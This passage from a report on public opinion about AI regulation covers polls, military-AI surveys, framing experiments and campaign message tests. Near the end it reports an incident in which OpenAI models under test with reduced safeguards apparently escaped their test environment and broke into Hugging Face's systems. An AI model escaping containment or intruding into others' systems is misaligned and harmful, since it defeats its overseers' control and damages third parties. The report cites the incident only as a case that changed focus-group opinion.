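| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Safety matters more | Staying at the forefront of innovation matters more | 81% | 14% |

These results are compatible with wanting the US to lead. Someone who rates US leadership at 8 out of 10 and safety at 9 would count towards RAND's 72 per cent and still choose safety when forced to pick. In Change Research's survey, 62 per cent of voters wanted strict rules and 65 per cent thought preserving the US lead over China was a worthwhile goal, so at least 27 per cent must have held both views. Support for preserving the lead ranged from 53 per cent among Democrats to 80 per cent among Republicans.

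It matters more that these majorities recur than how large they are, because pollsters can word a question to make either answer more attractive. The AI Policy Institute also asked whether people preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible, and 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans did. But its description of the careful approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who worried only about China could have picked it. Quinnipiac's question contrasted safety with "innovation", which is a less compelling alternative than national security.

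In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI regulation if it might cede the American lead to China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority still wanted the stricter rules, and that more Republicans favoured than opposed them. This is the best evidence that majority support for caution holds when the question mentions competition with China. However, the word "cede" implies that the United States is ahead, and Pew's survey two months later found that only 12 per cent of adults thought it was more advanced than China. People who do not believe in an American lead may feel that they lose nothing by risking it.

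Politico's poll is the exception, with respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind in order to reduce the risk from AI. Goddard notes that Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Politico asked about slowing down, whereas Change Research asked about rules. Voters may assume that good rules need not slow anyone down much, as they assume about rules for food or aircraft. If this explains the different results, some of the support for regulation depends on that assumption, and opponents could reduce support by persuading voters that it is wrong.

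None of these questions shows what people would accept if China refused to slow down, or how much more restraint they would want if it agreed, although a state's choice in the two-state game can depend on what the other state does. The AI Policy Institute's first question comes closest, but it describes restricting other countries through American power rather than an agreement. Older polls in the review by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues suggest that people like the idea of joint action but doubt that it will work. In July 2023, after hearing arguments for each, 41 per cent of US voters preferred international regulation of AI and 24 per cent preferred national regulation. Yet 58 per cent of British adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. A campaign for a treaty may have to work harder to show that states can verify compliance than to convince people that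 AI is dangerous.

### Military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on public opinion about military uses of AI. For this study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much autonomy the AI had.

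| | AI supports decisions | A human stays in the loop | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

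In every country, people supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones. The gap was wide in the European countries and narrower in China and Taiwan, where support was higher for every use. The three non-lethal uses got similar ratings. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the human role shrank, and was lowest in every country for the system that destroys enemy units by itself.

The lowest-rated system averaged below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it averaged 3.89. (The article gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The question described the system as a defence system, and people would probably have given a lower rating to a weapon that seeks out targets. Even so, campaigners against autonomous weapons cannot assume that most people already agree with them, and campaigners against military AI in general have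 a harder task.

Jungherr and colleagues tested three explanations for these attitudes. People might judge military AI as they judge AI in general, object on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions, or apply their views on military force. The researchers measured all three and estimated how well each predicted average support for the six uses, holding the others constant.

General views of AI were the strongest predictor of support for military AI. A respondent who scored one point higher on a seven-point measure of AI's benefits to society scored 0.45 points higher on support. One more point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, was associated with 0.17 points more support. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no relationship with average support (−0.01), but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system on its own. Its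 standardised coefficient, which allows comparison between predictors with different spreads, was −0.17, compared with 0.74 for perceived benefits. Many people evidently dislike fully autonomous lethal weapons without also disliking software that picks targets for a pilot.

People who saw more risk in AI supported its military use slightly more (0.10), although the researchers had predicted the reverse. They suggest that some respondents fear AI because it is powerful, expect other states to build it, and conclude that their own armed forces need it too. If so, race pressure would be influencing public opinion, and frightening messages about AI could raise support for military development. The researchers also suggest that people who rate AI as risky may just think it is important. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

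Another possible explanation is that some people tend to give high ratings whatever the question, which alone would make agreement with "AI is risky" and "military AI is appropriate" rise together. This tendency might also explain why confidence in the international order predicted more support, again contrary to the researchers' expectation. Controlling for the other answers should remove some of this effect, but probably not all. The coefficient is therefore not a good reason for campaigners to abandon warnings about risk.

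Rivalry with particular countries played only a small part in support for military AI at the start of 2026. Differences between countries accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in support. Distrust of Russia was associated with greater support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. Trust or distrust of China made no clear difference anywhere, even in the United States and Taiwan. A single survey cannot detect year-to-year changes like those Wlezien found during the Cold War.

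### High concern, low priority

People gave all these answers when pollsters asked them about AI. Only about 1 per cent bring it up unprompted, according to Gallup.

Slightly more people name AI as a priority when they choose from a list of issues. The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters for their top two issues in late May and early June 2026, and 6 per cent included AI, according to Jain in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In the same poll, 27 per cent thought extinction from AI likely, and a quarter of all voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top issues. About 2 per cent therefore both expected extinction and gave AI priority, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected it.

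A September poll of 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last among 13 issues. Half of the voters also said AI was moving too fast, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The organisation that received the poll had just been founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. AI's low rank is more believable because Bores had good reason to want it to rank high.

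Some respondents who predicted the end of humanity but cared more about grocery prices presumably answered the extinction question without much thought. Others may believe their answer and feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator* when Ortutay and Sanders interviewed him, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A campaign that makes such people more frightened without offering them something to do may not change their priorities.

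Many people also expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In May 2023, 64 per cent of British adults thought that robotics and AI would destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14 per cent worried about their own current job, according to Dreksler, Clare and colleagues. People may be growing more worried about their own work. The share of American adults fairly or very worried that their type of work would be automated in their lifetime rose from 23 per cent in 2021 to 31 per cent in early 2025.

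Rankings may also understate how much AI matters to people, because its effects overlap with other issues on the list. Theusch's main concern about AI is losing his job to self-driving trucks. If a pollster asked him for the most important problem facing the country, he might well say "jobs", and the pollster would not count him as an AI voter. A campaign could reach him by talking about jobs, but he might then support help for drivers rather than limits on frontier developers. Leicht fears that a mass movement would drift in this way.

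Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. That figure shows which side people favour, whereas the rankings show how much the issue matters to them. No pre-election poll of this kind can show how people voted in November.

Neither party yet has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. A party might see an opportunity in this, but it might also conclude that voters who rank AI last will not reward it for taking on a rich industry. In Culpepper's account of quiet politics, companies have an advantage when an issue has low salience, so broad support for regulation does not by itself remove that advantage.

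### Weak answers and interested sponsors

Many people have not thought about AI policy before a pollster asks about it. A third of Pew's respondents were unsure whether China or the United States was ahead in AI, and people who are unsure of that can hardly have a considered view of the consequences of falling behind. They often answer anyway, based on whatever the question brings to mind. These answers are real reactions, but a different question or a hostile advertisement could easily change them.

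Researchers also lack good tools for telling durable opinions from passing ones. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. Pollsters used different terms and time horizons. One might ask about automation within five years and another within a lifetime. The vast majority of the about 1,800 survey questions in the team's database were about what people believe about AI, and far fewer were about what they feel or do. Researchers need an experiment like the one Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran to find out whether hearing about an arms race changes opinion.

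Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, and it is worst among people who hurry through a survey. Roser left out polls from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, citing one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its own randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed. If careless answering can produce the first result, it can also add several points to the apparent support for an AI law.

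Agreement bias cannot account for all of that support. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues report that in an international survey from October 2022, 71 per cent of people disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. Agreement bias would have pushed them to agree with it. The trade-off questions provide a similar check, since respondents who must pick one of two options cannot simply say yes.

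Campaign groups that pay for polls, such as the AI Policy Institute and the Human Artistry Campaign, can choose the questions and publicise the results that suit them. The Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition of creative organisations that want limits on how AI companies use their members' work. Its survey found that Americans cared more about AI guardrails and copyright than about leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). AP-NORC, which had no such stake, also found that competing with China mattered less to people than keeping control of AI, so the order of preferences is probably right. The campaign also called the subject "a vote-moving issue", but the evidence for that is much weaker, because AI ranks low when voters compare issues.

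Surveys of support for a particular law need careful reading. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a survey on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A respondent might want only one of these two policies. Naming the bill's sponsors would attract some voters and repel others. Support would also depend on whether people heard any argument against the bill, such as the risk that China would continue developing AI alone.

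If agreement bias alone produced the 68 per cent support, with respondents who had an opinion split evenly, then 36 per cent of the sample must have had no opinion and said yes anyway (36 per cent plus half of the remaining 64). That is a large share, so most voters with an opinion probably did like what they heard.

The 68 per cent who chose a pause might not have done so if the pollster had offered something milder. That same month, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise summed up its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Sanders and Casar can fairly claim that most voters want slower development, but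 the 68 per cent does not show that most would pick a pause over a slowdown.

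## Randomised experiments on framing

RAND's survey could not show whether learning about AI makes people want their country to lead. Researchers have to control who hears a message to measure its effect on opinion.

### How random assignment works

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns some respondents to read a message. The rest, the control group, read nothing or something neutral, and then everyone answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, party, knowledge of AI and even traits nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message probably caused the difference.

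The average treatment effect is the average answer among people who got the message minus the average in the control group. Suppose 500 people who read a warning rate their support for strict rules at 4.7 out of 7 on average, and 500 who did not read it average 4.5, so the estimated effect is 0.2 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.39. The warning probably did something, but its effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

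An average can also hide opposite reactions. The same 0.2 points could mean that 20 per cent of readers moved up a point, or that 40 per cent moved up a point and 20 per cent moved down a point. This is a particular problem with messages about an AI race, because some readers may want to stop the race while others want to win it. If an experiment finds no average effect, either few people reacted or the two reactions cancelled out.

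### The arms-race experiment of 2018

The best-known experiment on this subject is now a piece of history. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. The United States and China, it said, were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter of the respondents read nothing else. The rest also read one of three messages:

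- **Nationalist:** The United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo from a National Security Council official compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- **War risks:** Both countries might hurry to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and cause a catastrophic accident, perhaps involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warned that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
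- **Common humanity:** This message gave the same warning about accidents in the same words, but ended with Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

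Zhang and Dafoe found a correlation of −0.05 between support for investing in military AI and support for cooperation, so the two were almost unrelated. If people had treated the policies as alternatives, the correlation would have been close to −1. The correlation was a little stronger, at −0.12, among people who had read the war-risks message, so the message may have made a few more of them see a conflict between the two policies.

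Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment. The table uses the percentages in Zhang and Dafoe's appendix. The average scores leave out people who answered "I don't know".

| Message | Agree with more military investment | Disagree | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 0.62 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 0.54 |
| War risks | 46.1% | 19.8% | 0.43 |
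| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 0.61 |

Zhang and Dafoe write that the war-risks message reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The share who agreed fell by only 3.3 percentage points. The 27 per cent is probably a relative change in the average score, which fell by 0.19 points, or 31 per cent of the control group's score. A statistical adjustment probably accounts for the difference between 27 and 31 per cent.

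That percentage means little because it depends on how the researchers number the answers. If they had used 1 to 5 instead of −2 to 2, the same shift would have taken the average from 3.62 to 3.43, a fall of 5 per cent. The report's summary describes the result better when it says that the message "slightly decreases" support. The shift was about 0.17 standard deviations, twice the average effect of deep canvassing, but Zhang and Dafoe measured it straight after people had read the message.

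The result is also uncertain. Based on the group sizes, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.35 points, and weighting the sample would widen this range. Testing three messages on two statements also gave six chances to find an effect. If no message had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would appear significant.

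The common-humanity message's lack of effect is also odd, since it contained the same warning about accidents. Perhaps Musk's reference to a world war explains the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning. Some of the gap could also be due to chance.

Campaigners can still take some reassurance from the 2018 experiment. Jungherr and colleagues' survey raised the possibility that frightening messages about AI increase support for its military use. In the experiment, a frightening message that blamed the race itself reduced support for military AI, if it had any effect, and the nationalist message did not increase support either.

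One reason may be that everyone, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe could compare ways of describing the race, but without a group that heard nothing about it, they could not measure the effect of the news itself. That would be even harder now, because many people in a new control group would have heard AI framed as a competition long before the survey began. Pew Research Center notes that President Trump has said the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that President Biden also stressed keeping AI technology away from adversaries like China.

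### Newer tests of the competition frame

Few researchers have tested the competition frame since then, and most of those who did asked about weapons. *AI on the Battlefield*, a preprint based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, comes closest to the 2018 experiment. Learning that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons made respondents more supportive of such weapons, but did not affect their support for international cooperation to limit military AI. They apparently wanted both the weapons and the limits, much as respondents in 2018 had wanted both investment and cooperation.

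The weapons message worked whether the countries building the weapons were rivals or allies. Fear of an enemy can't easily explain the effect in the case of allies. People may conclude that a weapon is acceptable, or at least inevitable, when friendly democracies have it.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz found something similar in an earlier experiment. In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms went away when they heard that adversaries already had autonomous weapons. Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found majority opposition to such weapons, criticised his design in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Horowitz had asked some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. In a real debate, opponents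 would dispute both claims, so the experiment shows what people think if they accept the military's case. Telling respondents that a rival is already building the weapons has the same weakness when the evidence for that claim is poor.

Opinion on AI weapons seems easy to shift. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing such weapons and 39 per cent favoured it. Opinions changed when people considered that another country might be developing them.

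Two experiments included people in China. In one, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. It made no difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Arguments about malfunctions may therefore work in rival countries as well as at home, if the governments there allow people to make them.

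*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an experiment that reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. This is worrying for advocates of regulation, since people often want the law to protect their privacy, and reminders of foreign rivalry made them less protective of it.

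None of these experiments tested whether mentioning China reduces support for compulsory safety tests on frontier models. Researchers could find out by asking Change Research's question about stricter rules with and without its reference to ceding the lead.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Campaigners must also choose which dangers to stress. Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this distraction suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk distracts people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people.

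Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, the first in February with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Other groups saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. They started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

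Respondents then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

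| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI could cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI could cause the present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
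| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these figures supports the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have a smaller impact, though the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In June, the effect was slightly positive. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way for the June estimate, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's. The two experiments differed, however. Half the May respondents were British, and each May respondent rated one statement of each kind rather than all of them.

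The other results suggest that a frightening headline may make people a little more suspicious of AI in general. People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, so groups that warn about loss of control can probably work with groups concerned about bias or jobs without undermining them. But Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that extinction warnings can build a movement, and ratings of risk cannot show whether they are right.

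The experiments also cannot show whether institutions get distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that they are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A respondent can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a regulator with ten staff has to decide what they will work on.

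The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks that people worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they rarely cooperate. Hoes draws a fairly cautious conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

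### Longer articles, fear and hope

Whole articles seem to change opinions more than a line or two of text. In one experiment with single-sentence messages and pictures, 58 per cent of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59 per cent of those who read a hopeful sentence and 55 per cent of those who read a grim one. In May 2024 another team gave Americans mock news articles of about 400 words. One article was on the benefits of AI and the other on its risks, and both covered the same topics, including health care, jobs and education.

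On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about risks lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points, while the article about benefits raised it by 0.24. The risk article increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the benefit article had no detectable effect on that support. Many readers evidently became more negative about AI without wanting much more from the federal government, perhaps because they already wanted regulation. The risk article also made people somewhat less confident that science can solve problems, which safety researchers might not want.

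These effects may be overstated because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to skim. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the groups started out the same size, the researchers compared patient readers with a wider mix of people, a difference that random assignment should prevent. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer, since the same rule applied to both. Support for AI development differed by 0.91 points between their readers.

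*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford, comparing frightening and hopeful articles about AI risk. A control group read no article. Everyone else read that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, in one of three versions. One emphasised the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

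The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9 per cent rated existential risk 7 out of 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The fearful article also raised support most for a proposed six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for the agency was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that hope is better than fear for winning support for regulation.

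Roniger thinks the hopeful article did well partly because readers found it more credible and came away believing that regulation would work. This would help explain why worry about AI does not always turn into demand for regulation. She says Republicans saw more risk in AI but were less supportive of regulating it. However, she measured belief in regulation after people had read the articles and did not assign it at random, so people who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to say that it works.

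The study also used only one article of each kind, so a difference between them might come from a particular example or phrase rather than from emotion. Roniger acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and says she finds it hard to draw solid recommendations from this study alone. Campaigners could reasonably treat her results as a reason to test a message that pairs a danger with a workable rule, but not yet as proof that it is the best one.

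### Choosing between regulatory proposals

Researchers can also randomise the policy itself. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI favoured either innovation or safety, relied on either government or the companies themselves, and worked either nationally or internationally. Respondents compared proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

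Safety mattered most to respondents, who picked proposals that favoured safety more often than those that favoured innovation, by a margin of 12 percentage points. This implies choice rates of about 56 and 44 per cent, but those rates include pairs in which both proposals had the same goal. If half of all pairs were like that, people chose safety in about 62 per cent of the pairs in which the goals differed. This is a clear majority, but smaller than the 81 per cent who put safety ahead of innovation in Quinnipiac's poll. The gap may exist because people also cared about the proposals' other features, or because some chose carelessly.

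Respondents preferred government regulation to self-regulation and international rules to national ones, but both margins were only about a quarter as large. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing.

The results from the two leading AI powers are less encouraging for a treaty. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. In Putnam's terms, public opinion does not obviously widen either country's win-set. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Americans strongly preferred safety, so a campaign in the United States can draw on more public support when it asks for domestic rules than when it asks for international ones.

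Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. If policy follows richer people's wishes when they differ from other people's, as Gilens and Page argued, the average preference for safety overstates the pressure on officials. But the same people had a stronger preference for government over company control, so their influence would not simply favour industry.

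This experiment shows how a policy's features affect people's choices, but not how to change their minds. People who thought AI was risky had a stronger preference for safety, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not assign that belief at random. The proposals also left out whether a rival country would accept the same rules.

### Time, opponents and reach

All these experiments measured opinions soon after people read a message, whereas an election or a vote in Congress may be months away. Nobody has measured how quickly the effects of arms-race messages fade, but if half the effect of the war-risks message disappeared every two weeks, a shift of 0.19 points would fall to about 0.01 after eight weeks.

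Research on other subjects suggests that some effects last. In a 2018 study that Zhang and Dafoe cite as a model for future work, Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had people read newspaper opinion pieces on various policies. Opinions moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted for at least a month. A full argument may be easier to remember than a headline or quotation. Campaigners could test this cheaply by surveying the same people again after a month.

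Opponents will also reply. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames in 2007 on two issues, a proposal to limit urban growth and a hate group's request to hold a rally. When people heard equally strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often. In later experiments they put weeks between opposing messages, and most people sided with whichever they had heard last. A safety campaign that persuades voters in spring could therefore lose them in October to advertisements about China.

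An experiment on AI and jobs suggests how much a counterargument can weaken a message. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A balanced statement, which gave both views, raised it by 4.0. Its effect was almost exactly the sum of the other two, so the optimistic case cancelled about 40 per cent of the pessimistic one. Replies in a real debate could cancel more, because an opponent who attacks the message is harsher than a single politician who weighs up both sides, and a warning about China may be a stronger reply than a promise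 of new jobs.

Researchers also test their messages on people who have agreed to take a survey, while a campaign has to reach people who are busy with something else. If only one voter in twenty saw the war-risks message, and it had the same effect as in the experiment, the average opinion of all voters would move by about 0.01 points. People who choose to read about AI may also respond differently from everyone else, and many will already agree with the campaign, as with readers of CeSIA's LinkedIn posts.

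People who are persuaded may still not act. About 43 per cent of participants in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues said they intended to sign a petition on AI, but only about 3 per cent signed.

To measure the effect on policy directly, researchers would have to run a campaign in randomly chosen electoral districts and compare how legislators voted. They would need many districts, because a legislator's party usually predicts votes better than any campaign does. National news would also spread the message to the control districts.

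## Campaigners' message tests and evidence on action

Few campaigners can afford a trial across electoral districts. Most test their messages by asking people which ones they find persuasive, or by watching small groups react to a script. Such tests are quick and use wording a campaign might adopt, but they provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised experiment.

### Ranking messages against each other

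In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Suppose a respondent sees one message each about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of children and weapons unknown.

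A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If 100 people saw a message, and 40 picked it as most compelling and 10 as least compelling, it would score (40 − 10) / 100, or 0.3. In the real test, each respondent answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages, so every message appeared about 3,500 times.

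Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. The three messages about children all did about equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Wording mattered a lot for mental health, where one message about a chatbot therapist lowered the theme's average. The paper's abstract reports that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but among 18- to 24-year-olds it came fourth out of six.

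This ranking does not measure how much any message changes people's minds. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the messages would be ranked from first to last whether all of them were persuasive or none were. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 in 100 readers to sign a petition, and one about extinction would get 11. Respondents who noticed the difference could put the two at opposite ends of the ranking, even though a campaign using the weaker message would lose only one signature in twelve. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so they could not estimate either number.

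Respondents were also predicting whether they themselves would act, which people do poorly. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one. Judgements of persuasiveness have some value. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude on the subject. But people who already agree with a message probably tend to call it effective, which would produce a correlation even if the message changed nobody's mind.

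Messages about economic unfairness also did well in a test by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked voters whether they agreed with statements about AI from prominent people. One of the two most popular statements was that AI was working against the working man and installing a rich and powerful elite. Only 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. People's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown could have inflated all these figures, but it should not have changed their order much.

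However, the appeal of the jobs message may not lead to political action. Trippenbach and colleagues describe focus groups in which people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Such a person could rank the jobs message first and then look for a training course rather than write to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction did badly. People push away reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Roniger's experiment is some evidence against the first, since her frightening article raised support for a pause more than her other two did.

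The third reason seems more plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues note that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, and they think it did so because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered wartime bombing. If they are right, warnings about AI catastrophe should become more persuasive once people have a real case to think of.

### Dial tests before and after a real incident

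Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which this seems to have happened. Engagious is a messaging firm that also runs monthly focus groups of swing voters with NPR (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. The firm tested scripts on AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026, and again in August.

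The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

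Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people no longer saw talk of catastrophic risk as fearmongering. Conservatives became grudgingly willing to accept government regulation, though they preferred specific rules to the idea of "more regulation".

These were focus groups, and the firm doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the work. For the August version, it also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have made the script more persuasive. Engagious could have isolated the effect of the incident by randomly giving some of the August groups the old warnings.

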